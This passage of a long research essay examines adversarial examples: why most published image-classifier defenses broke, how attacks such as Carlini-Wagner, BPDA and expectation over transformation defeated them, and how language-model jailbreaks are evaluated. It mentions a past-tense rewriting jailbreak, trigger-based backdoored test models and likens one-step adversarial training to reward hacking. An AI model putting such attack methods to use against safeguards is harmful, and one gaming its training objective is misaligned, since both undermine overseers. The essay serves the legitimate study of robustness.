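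If breaking and building defenses take different skills, defenses by attack researchers should hold up about as often as comparable defenses by other people, once both have faced equally serious attacks. Successful builders should stand out for other abilities, such as proving theorems or training large models well. It would count against this view if attack researchers' defenses did clearly better under the same scrutiny, particularly when the researchers used what they had learned from flaws they found themselves.

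A small record can't settle whether attack experience helps people build better defenses. For example, three of ten defenses by attack researchers might hold, compared with one of ten by other people. If prior attack work made no difference and the four successes fell at random among the twenty defenses, at least three would still belong to attack researchers about 29% of the time.

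## The view that the broken defenses show a hard problem, not poor builders

Almost everyone who built a defense against adversarial examples failed. Perhaps the problem is just very hard, in which case the failures are weak evidence about who is good at building defenses, just as a teacher can't identify the good students from an exam on which nearly everyone scores zero.

Carlini has supplied much of the material for this view, though he doesn't put it in quite these terms. In 2024 he presented *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to alignment researchers as a warning about their own future. He was surprised that the field failed under unusually good conditions. An attacker can use gradient descent to find an image classifier's flaws almost automatically, whereas people have to find the bugs in a compiled C++ program one by one because gradient descent doesn't work on it. Carlini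 says he can tell within two days whether a new defense works. Yet after more than 9,000 papers, models under attack still can't reliably tell a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. When people object that he picks on weak papers, he replies that even the best results, which in 2020 seemed to be on course for about 90% robust accuracy, have since levelled off.

In the slides for an earlier talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compares how much security different fields expect. Cryptographers want an attacker's chance of success to be 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider a cipher broken if it rises to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, attacks succeed about half the time against a good defense, and people call a defense broken when they always succeed. Carlini concludes that the field resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it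 a mathematical theory in the 1940s. If he is right, Schneier's advice may not carry over well, because Schneier was writing for people who already had good ciphers to study.

### Whether the threat model asks too much

Carlini suggests that the field may have set itself too hard a problem by giving the attacker full access to the model and the freedom to change any pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* partly tests this idea. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the pictures in its test, described earlier. Of the 2,629 pictures that had fooled its best model, the team used these labels to judge 727 invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

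| | All attacked pictures | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

So the threat model requires some things that people can't do either. But the invalid pictures make up only a little over a quarter of the model's errors, and people lead by about 17 percentage points in both columns. That lead is uncertain, because the attacks targeted the model and people might do worse against attacks designed for them.

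More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. The same study trained many models and fitted formulas relating robustness to model size and the amount and quality of training data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the study's best model. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude can't be trusted very far, and a better training method would change it, but it suggests that relying on bigger models is a poor plan.

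### Why language models may be harder to test

Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose their problem carefully. He told them they are going to lose if solving it also requires solving adversarial examples. He said there are many ways to avoid this but didn't name any. One might be to limit the harm a deceived model can do, instead of trying to make it impossible to deceive. He also thinks attacks are useful to people who worry only about accidents, because a failure that someone can't cause by trying hard is very unlikely to happen by chance.

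He expects language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. An attacker on a classifier only has to change the label. For a language model, nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever the model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that formula wouldn't be enough, because an attacker who follows gradients needs a score that improves smoothly as he gets closer. Researchers get around this by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". That sometimes works, but when it fails, some other way of asking might still succeed. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't move one word slightly towards another the way he can make a pixel slightly brighter.

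Carlini conceded to a questioner that text might be easier to defend than images. An image can have a million continuous values, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000. But he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defense worked. By his figures there are still 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, more than the number of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, so checking every prompt is no more feasible than checking every change to the picture.

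Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, put more of the blame on researchers' choices. They argue that the field pursued better benchmark numbers without rigorous, standardized tests, which rewarded improvised defenses that only seemed to work. Later studies broke more than 50 defenses from leading conferences, many of them with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. The difficulty of the problem explains why a defense isn't robust, but not why its designers reported that it was when an available test would have shown otherwise.

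Schwinn and colleagues fear that research on language models will repeat this with less chance of correction. They give several reasons:

- Another language model often decides whether an answer is harmful, and studies they cite found that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing.
- Some benchmarks combine harmful answers with copyright violations. A model whose developer never tried to prevent copying then looks less robust than it is.
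- An attack on an image classifier with no limit on its changes should always succeed, since it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, the test is faulty. In early 2025, automatic attacks on language models often failed even without a limit, and people writing jailbreaks by hand did better.
- Testing a large model is expensive, so fewer outsiders will check a published defense.

They propose that researchers study smaller problems with clear answers. For example, they could train a model to reveal a key only after a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could test whether an algorithm finds it. They also want more work on open models and shared leaderboards.

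They raise a good objection to their own proposal, that work on small problems can miss the attacks that matter. People, not an automatic attack, discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got it past most leading models. They also note an advantage for defenders that fits Carlini's concession. A filter can check what a request or an answer means, whereas early image detectors had to look for tiny changes in pixels and mostly failed.

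### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on adversarial examples. It resisted attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. They then proved that a shortage of data can cause such a gap, using a simple setting:

1. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1.
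2. The example equals y·θ plus random noise. The entries of θ, which the learner doesn't know, have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4).
3. The learner sees n labelled examples. The attacker may then change every number in a new example by up to ε.

Without an attacker, a single training example is enough to train a classifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time. Under attack, the number of examples needed for the same error rate grows as ε²·√d. With fewer than roughly ε²·√d / log d examples, no learning method does much better than a coin flip. Both bounds leave out constants. For a fixed ε, inputs with four times as many values therefore need about twice as much data.

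The reason is similar to the one for the linear classifier earlier. A classifier that learns from one example has weights that are mostly noise. On an ordinary new example, the effects of this noise largely cancel, but an attacker pushes each input number against its weight, so the effects add up. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of √n, so with enough examples, too little is left for the attacker to exploit.

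The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every number is +1 or −1. Rounding each number in an input to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single training example is enough again. A similar step helped considerably on handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

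The extra data also doesn't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the first setting and tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained an ordinary classifier, used it to label 500,000 extra pictures, and trained a robust model on the original and extra pictures together. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for a similar method without the extra pictures. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones.

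A shortage of data was therefore a real obstacle that researchers could partly remove. But the data helped only when the training method was also designed for robustness. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 pictures with ordinary training, the model scored 96.4% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which unlimited data wouldn't help. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label.

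The average of all the weak features is centered 0.03 on the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the center to 0.03 on the wrong side, and a classifier that uses this average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attack is far too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

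Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier has ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

This setting assumes that no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, which may not be true of pictures. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that pictures from different classes in standard datasets are well separated, and proved that a classifier with both qualities should therefore exist. They blame training methods, which either fail to keep the model's output steady around each picture or don't generalize well enough to new pictures. *Understanding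 and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the tradeoff to limited data, and proves that the method Carmon and colleagues used removes it in one simple linear problem. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, proved that in some simple settings more data can make robust models fall further behind ordinary ones on unaltered inputs before they start to catch up.

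A robust classifier could also exist without anyone being able to train it. Human vision shows that robust recognition is possible, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that this doesn't mean a model can learn it from a dataset.

A conflict with accuracy explains only a small part of the poor results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's errors under attack into pictures it already gets wrong and pictures it gets wrong only because of the attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of unaltered pictures wrong, and the attack made it get another 41.5% wrong. In the example with one strong feature, a model can reach 95% robust accuracy by giving up less than five points of ordinary accuracy, but nobody has achieved such a favorable trade-off on CIFAR-10.

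### Why a few methods held

Some defenses held, so the problem was not simply too hard. The work of Tsipras and colleagues may explain why, because it shows that a robust solution can exist even when ordinary training leads away from it. In their setting, they proved that a standard way of training a linear classifier gives over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same classifier against the attacker gives 95% for both.

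Carlini's slides list adversarial training as the first class of effective defenses and leave the second blank. Certified defenses could arguably fill that blank, though they usually sacrifice more accuracy. This suggests that most ideas fail on this problem and a few work moderately well. Choosing one of those few may take skill, but once someone has published it, others can use it and improve it with more data.

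Even the best models are still a long way from human vision. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered pictures of random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that they showed, say, a cat. They then measured how many independent directions these pictures varied in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. The number was about 250 for the most robust networks, and across 18 networks it tended to be lower for the more robust ones.

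Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody will solve adversarial examples without bringing this number close to the human one, and that aligning AI systems may be harder still. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high number may partly be a measure of fragility rather than its cause. If a network is easy to fool, a slight change to the noise makes it confident, so the altered pictures vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did.

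If the difficulty of the problem explains most of the broken defenses, success should depend more on the method than on who uses it. An attack researcher who tries an untested defense idea should fail about as often as anyone else, and a newcomer who competently trains a model on strong adversarial examples should usually get a model that withstands attacks.

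## How attack researchers broke published defenses

In most published breaks, researchers found adversarial examples that the defense had made harder to find but had not removed. They had to work out why existing attacks failed on that defense and change the attack accordingly, which they did with a fairly small set of techniques.

### Attacking the raw scores

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores Z into probabilities F that add up to 1:

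F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. It works well for training but can mislead an attacker, because it barely changes while the model is confident. If a model is choosing between cat and dog, and the correct label, cat, leads by 10 in raw score, cutting the lead to 9 raises the loss by only 0.00008. Cutting the lead from 1 to 0 raises the loss by 0.38, nearly 5,000 times as much, although the lead shrinks by the same amount. At a lead of 500, the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

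Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built an attack that works on the raw scores instead. PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a label t of the attacker's choice:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

- ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared distance between the altered picture x′ and the original x, which is the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.
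- The difference inside f is how far label t trails the highest-scoring other label. Reducing it from 10 to 9 lowers f by 1, and so does reducing it from 1 to 0.
- κ is how far ahead label t has to get before f stops falling. A higher κ gives adversarial examples that the model labels more confidently.
- c sets the balance between the two goals. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the picture changes more than it has to. The attacker tries up to 20 values of c, narrowing the range each time.

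Every colour value also has to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in that range for any w, and then let gradient descent change w freely.

Carlini and Wagner chose the loss function f by testing seven candidates on a network that reads handwritten digits. With randomly chosen target labels, three candidates based on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of pictures. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but it needed changes about 25% larger than the raw-score loss did. They attribute this to the gradient of cross-entropy, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture and ½ at the nearest adversarial example. If c, the weight on the loss, is large enough to start the attack, it is about half a million times too large near the adversarial example.

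Carlini and Wagner's attacks were not always much better than earlier ones on undefended networks. When the attacker could change every value by a little (the ℓ∞ measure), taking many small FGSM steps also succeeded on every handwritten digit and CIFAR-10 picture, with changes of about the same size. The raw-score loss mattered more when a defense had inflated the scores. Defensive distillation, for example, made the scores about 80 times larger. Every earlier attack that Carlini and Wagner tried against it failed, while theirs always succeeded.

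### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

By 2017 some researchers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took the first seven papers that proposed this, which contained ten detectors, and tested them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

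- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the undefended classifier.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but not its parameters. The attacker trains a similar one on other data, attacks that, and hopes that the result also works on the real one.

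Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. One detector caught 99% of the examples from older, weaker attacks. It caught 81% of those from the Carlini and Wagner attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

The perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector together. Carlini and Wagner did this by treating "adversarial" as one more class, with the raw score

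(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

where D(x) is positive when the detector rejects the picture. Assuming that the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector would reject. The attacker can then run the existing attack on this combined classifier and ask for an ordinary label. One detector had caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on handwritten digits. The combined attack always got past it, and the average distance from the original picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

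The same method failed against a detector that used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. The detector ran the network 30 times, rejected a picture if the predictions varied too much, and caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their objective, which measured the variation in probabilities and so had the uneven gradient described above. They replaced it with the sum of the raw-score losses over many fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the attack needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

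Attack researchers sometimes found that a defense relied on a quirk of its dataset. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had proposed detecting adversarial pictures of digits by a statistical difference from ordinary ones. The digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the detector was picking up the slight changes that typical attacks make to them. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them.

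Attackers often succeeded with limited knowledge, too. The designers of one detector had trained it with an extra "adversarial" class. An attacker who had only a substitute model succeeded against it 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network.

None of the ten defenses withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker, but all were early proposals, and seven had no released code. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those seven, so some of the versions they broke may have differed from the originals. They also measured how much the attack had to change an input, not robust accuracy under a fixed limit on that change, so their results can't be compared directly with leaderboard percentages.

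### Three ways to lose the gradient

Adding a detector is only one way to frustrate an attacker. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defense can mask its gradients:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or point in the wrong direction, usually because some step of the defense isn't smooth.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defense makes random choices.
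- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. A hundred steps that each multiply the gradient by 0.9 leave 0.003% of it, and a hundred that multiply it by 1.1 make it nearly 14,000 times larger.

Rounding is one way a defense can shatter gradients. Suppose a defense rounds every colour value, on the 0 to 255 scale, to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the classifier, in the hope of erasing small changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the original value is the slope of the loss at the rounded value times the slope of the rounding function. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so this gradient is almost always 0, and PGD has no direction to move in.

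The answer is a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, rounding included, but replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in when calculating the gradient backwards. Since rounding changes each value only a little, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing and has slope 1. Take a colour value of 99, which rounds to 96, and suppose that a higher value would raise the loss. With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the attack goes like this:

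1. The attacker calculates the gradient at 96, finds that it is positive, and raises the original value to 101. This still rounds to 96, so the loss doesn't change.
2. The gradient is the same, and the attacker raises the value to 103, which also rounds to 96.
3. The attacker raises it to 105, which rounds to 112. The classifier's input has jumped by 16, although the attacker has used only 6 of the permitted 8.

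If the attacker had needed to lower this pixel, the change would have had no effect, because 91 still rounds to 96. But if colour values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about half of them to the next multiple of 16 in the desired direction, which shifts each of those by 16 instead of 8. The average shift is therefore about the same as without rounding, and the linear classifier described earlier would lose about as much of its score.

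Real networks are nonlinear, and the stand-in makes every gradient slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker also has to keep the real defense in the forward calculation. On two defenses, Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward calculations either failed completely or was many times less effective.

For random defenses, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation. If t is a random transformation of the picture, then

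∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

so the average of several sampled gradients estimates the gradient of the average result. One defense enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly bigger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had dismissed an attack on many combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled some at each step and cut the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

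Reparameterization is an attack on defenses that clean up a picture in a long loop. The attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z for an adversarial example. This avoids having to compute a gradient through the loop, which would be unusable. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures, which a perfect cleaning step would leave unchanged. The real cleaning step was imperfect and altered them, so the attack failed. They used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

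### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues developed these techniques in order to test the defenses at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They took every accepted paper that claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a proof. That left out two certified defenses and one that claimed to resist only attackers without access to the model. The remaining nine did as follows, on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits or ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes:

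| Defense | Gradient problem | Test pictures | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Image transformations, including rounding | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random removal of neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
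| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two. The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the perturbation budgets and images differ.

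This count is better evidence than most in the field because the attackers took every eligible paper at the conference instead of picking easy targets, but it covers only nine papers from one year. One of the seven is also doubtful, since the neighbour-distance detector's designers stressed that they hadn't meant it as a defense. Athalye and colleagues didn't need any of their new techniques to beat it. They made very confident adversarial examples against the original classifier, and the detector missed them.

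### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

By 2020 designers tested nearly all new defenses with some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences before they knew which would fail, and published all thirteen results. Because they chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, their sample can't show what share of all defenses would fail.

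In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Florian Tramèr and his colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, though accuracy didn't always fall to zero. They had expected one defense, a set of adversarially trained detectors, to resist them. Their attacks reduced its accuracy from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another.

One of the easiest breaks was of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions a program averages. The designers had trained the models to disagree about the wrong labels, and reported 48% accuracy under attack. They had used only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own code and made the attack stronger bit by bit:

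| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts on each picture | 7% |
| A second published attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

None of this required understanding the defense. There had also been a warning sign in the original results, where the ensemble beat a leading adversarially trained model at one budget.

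A detector called The Odds are Odd took more thought to attack. It adds random noise to a picture and checks how the model's raw scores change, assuming that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary pictures. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues split its test into two parts and saw why existing attacks failed. The detector could catch PGD because that attack raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label. It could also catch the Carlini and Wagner attack, which makes the smallest change it can, so the picture is only just on the wrong side of the boundary and a little noise moves it back across.

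They therefore needed adversarial examples that were as confident and as stable as an ordinary picture. They picked an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and minimized

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

which makes the raw scores of the altered picture match those of xₜ. The detector caught 17% of these in its basic version. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, which is fewer than the ordinary pictures it rejects by mistake. More steps of PGD would not have worked, because PGD was pursuing a goal that the detector could recognize.

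Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks therefore can't be automated. The two cases support the first claim, because running ten times as many steps would not have fooled the detector, and breaking the ensemble did not require matching raw scores. The second doesn't follow as easily, since a program could in principle choose among several strategies.

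### How much was new

Tramèr and colleagues say that earlier attackers often had to invent techniques, whereas their own attacks needed only well-known tools. They conclude that the designers' tests fell short in method rather than technology. The earlier inventions also owed a lot to existing work. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described replacing a step that has no useful gradient with the identity function in 2013, as a way to train networks, and Athalye had introduced averaging over random transformations in 2017. Even breaking defensive distillation did not strictly require the new attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already broken it on 96.4% of handwritten digits by shrinking the inputs to softmax and making two other small changes to an older attack. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the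 Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler methods also work.

Breaking the defenses took diagnosis as well as patience. By Tramèr and colleagues' classification, six of their thirteen attacks involved rewriting the objective, and only the ensemble defense fell to better optimization alone. In most of the other cases, someone had to read the paper and the code, guess which part was making attacks fail, and test the guess. They could use existing tools, but they had to work out each defense's weakness afresh. This probably didn't take exceptional talent, since another team independently found nearly the same attack on The Odds are Odd.

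Diagnosing these failures can help builders, because adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack that supplies its examples. ME-Net, another of the thirteen defenses, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, but the attack they trained against didn't average over the random deletions. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over them, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had made the model worse. A builder who knew how to attack randomized defenses could have trained against the stronger attack, or noticed that the combination wasn't helping.

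Some attack researchers also suggested repairs. After breaking the adversarially trained detectors, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that each detector had been trained to reject altered pictures from other classes, but never to accept altered pictures from its own class. They suggested training every detector on all the altered pictures, but did not test the idea.

Attack researchers' suggestions for defenses have not always worked. In 2017, after finding the dropout detector the hardest to defeat, Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction for future defenses. A year later, the two ICLR defenses in the table that relied mainly on randomness both fell to 0%, though neither used the design Carlini and Wagner had tested.

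## Defenses by attack researchers that were themselves broken

Several researchers who had published attacks later proposed defenses that others broke, some within months. Many of these researchers had tested their defenses against attacks they had helped invent. The defenses stopped those attacks but did not eliminate the adversarial examples.

### Defensive distillation

In November 2015, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others described an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The same month, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, proposed a way to stop it. The defense paper cites the attack as earlier work, so it narrowly counts as a defense by attack researchers.

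The method divides the raw scores Z by a constant T, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into the probabilities F:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

An ordinary classifier has T = 1, and a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If a network has to choose between a 7 and a 1, and the 7 leads by 4 in raw score, the 7 gets a probability of 98% at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 20. Training then goes as follows:

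1. The designers train a first network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. They run it on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. They train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the labels.
4. They use the second network with the temperature back at 1.

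Papernot and colleagues expected this to help in two ways. The recorded probabilities show which digits look alike, so the second network shouldn't become too confident about unclear ones. The high temperature should also make the network less sensitive to small changes. With two classes, if d is the lead in raw score and p is the probability of the leading class, a small change to one pixel x has this effect:

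∂p/∂x = (1/T) · p(1 − p) · ∂d/∂x

They argued from a general version of this formula that raising T makes the effect smaller as long as the raw scores stay the same. But the effect can grow even then, because p(1 − p) also depends on T. With a lead of 10, raising T from 1 to 20 makes the effect about 260 times larger. They also expected the network to stay insensitive after step 4, since its weights don't change, but wrote that this needed more formal analysis.

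Papernot and colleagues took 100 pictures from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. At T = 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients an attacker would use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the designers believed was why the defense worked.

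To give a class 99% probability at T = 100, the network needs a lead of about 460 in its raw scores, instead of 4.6 at T = 1, so training makes the raw scores roughly 100 times larger. When the temperature goes back to 1, a lead of 460 is so large that the computed gradient rounds to zero, as explained earlier, which is gradient masking. Multiplying every raw score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, so it doesn't make any picture harder to misclassify.

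In July 2016 Carlini and Wagner broke the defense with the modified attack described earlier, which divides the raw scores by T again. The attack succeeded on 96% of digits and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an undefended network. They warn that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Against Carlini and Wagner's later raw-score attack, distillation increased the average distance between the original and the adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit marginal. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the benefit was far smaller than the designers had claimed.

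Parts of this break are unclear. Papernot's attack, as published, used raw scores, but the designers told Carlini and Wagner that they had tested distillation with a version that used probabilities. Vanishing gradients explain why that version failed. Carlini and Wagner found that the raw-score version failed too. They blamed the larger scores, but multiplying all the scores by the same number wouldn't change which pixels the attack picks. FGSM also kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T, which they say they can't explain. Papernot's team had claimed that it would still fail in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Papernot and colleagues later extended distillation to deal with its numerical problems.

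### One-step and ensemble adversarial training

Goodfellow had already co-written the 2013 attack paper with Szegedy when he proposed a practical form of adversarial training in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of two losses, one on the ordinary picture and one on its FGSM version:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples throughout training, so they always target the current model. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.25, it reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the model had become "somewhat resistant".

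In the original evaluation, FGSM examples made on the undefended model caused a 19.6% error rate on the defended model, slightly higher than examples made with the defended model's own gradients. Knowing a model should never make an attack on it weaker, so the defended model's gradients were probably misleading.

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples. They concluded that it should resist black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that it didn't.

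Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network can reach a low loss in one-step adversarial training either by becoming robust or by developing a loss that curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step points in a poor direction. In the second case, the adversarial examples it trains on are weak, so it classifies them correctly without becoming more robust.

The ImageNet network had done the second of these. The changes that one-step and multi-step attacks make to a picture had a cosine similarity of 0.13 in an ordinary network and 0.02 in the defended one, where 1 would mean the same direction. One-step examples made with the defended network's own gradients fooled it 26.6% of the time, while those made on an ordinary network fooled it 36.3% of the time.

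Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what the designer wanted. It is a small, well-measured case of a model exploiting a mistake in how its developers score it, and such exploitation would count against Pope's view of training.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model could defeat the defense almost completely by using a multi-step attack. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured an accuracy of 1.5% under this kind of attack, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

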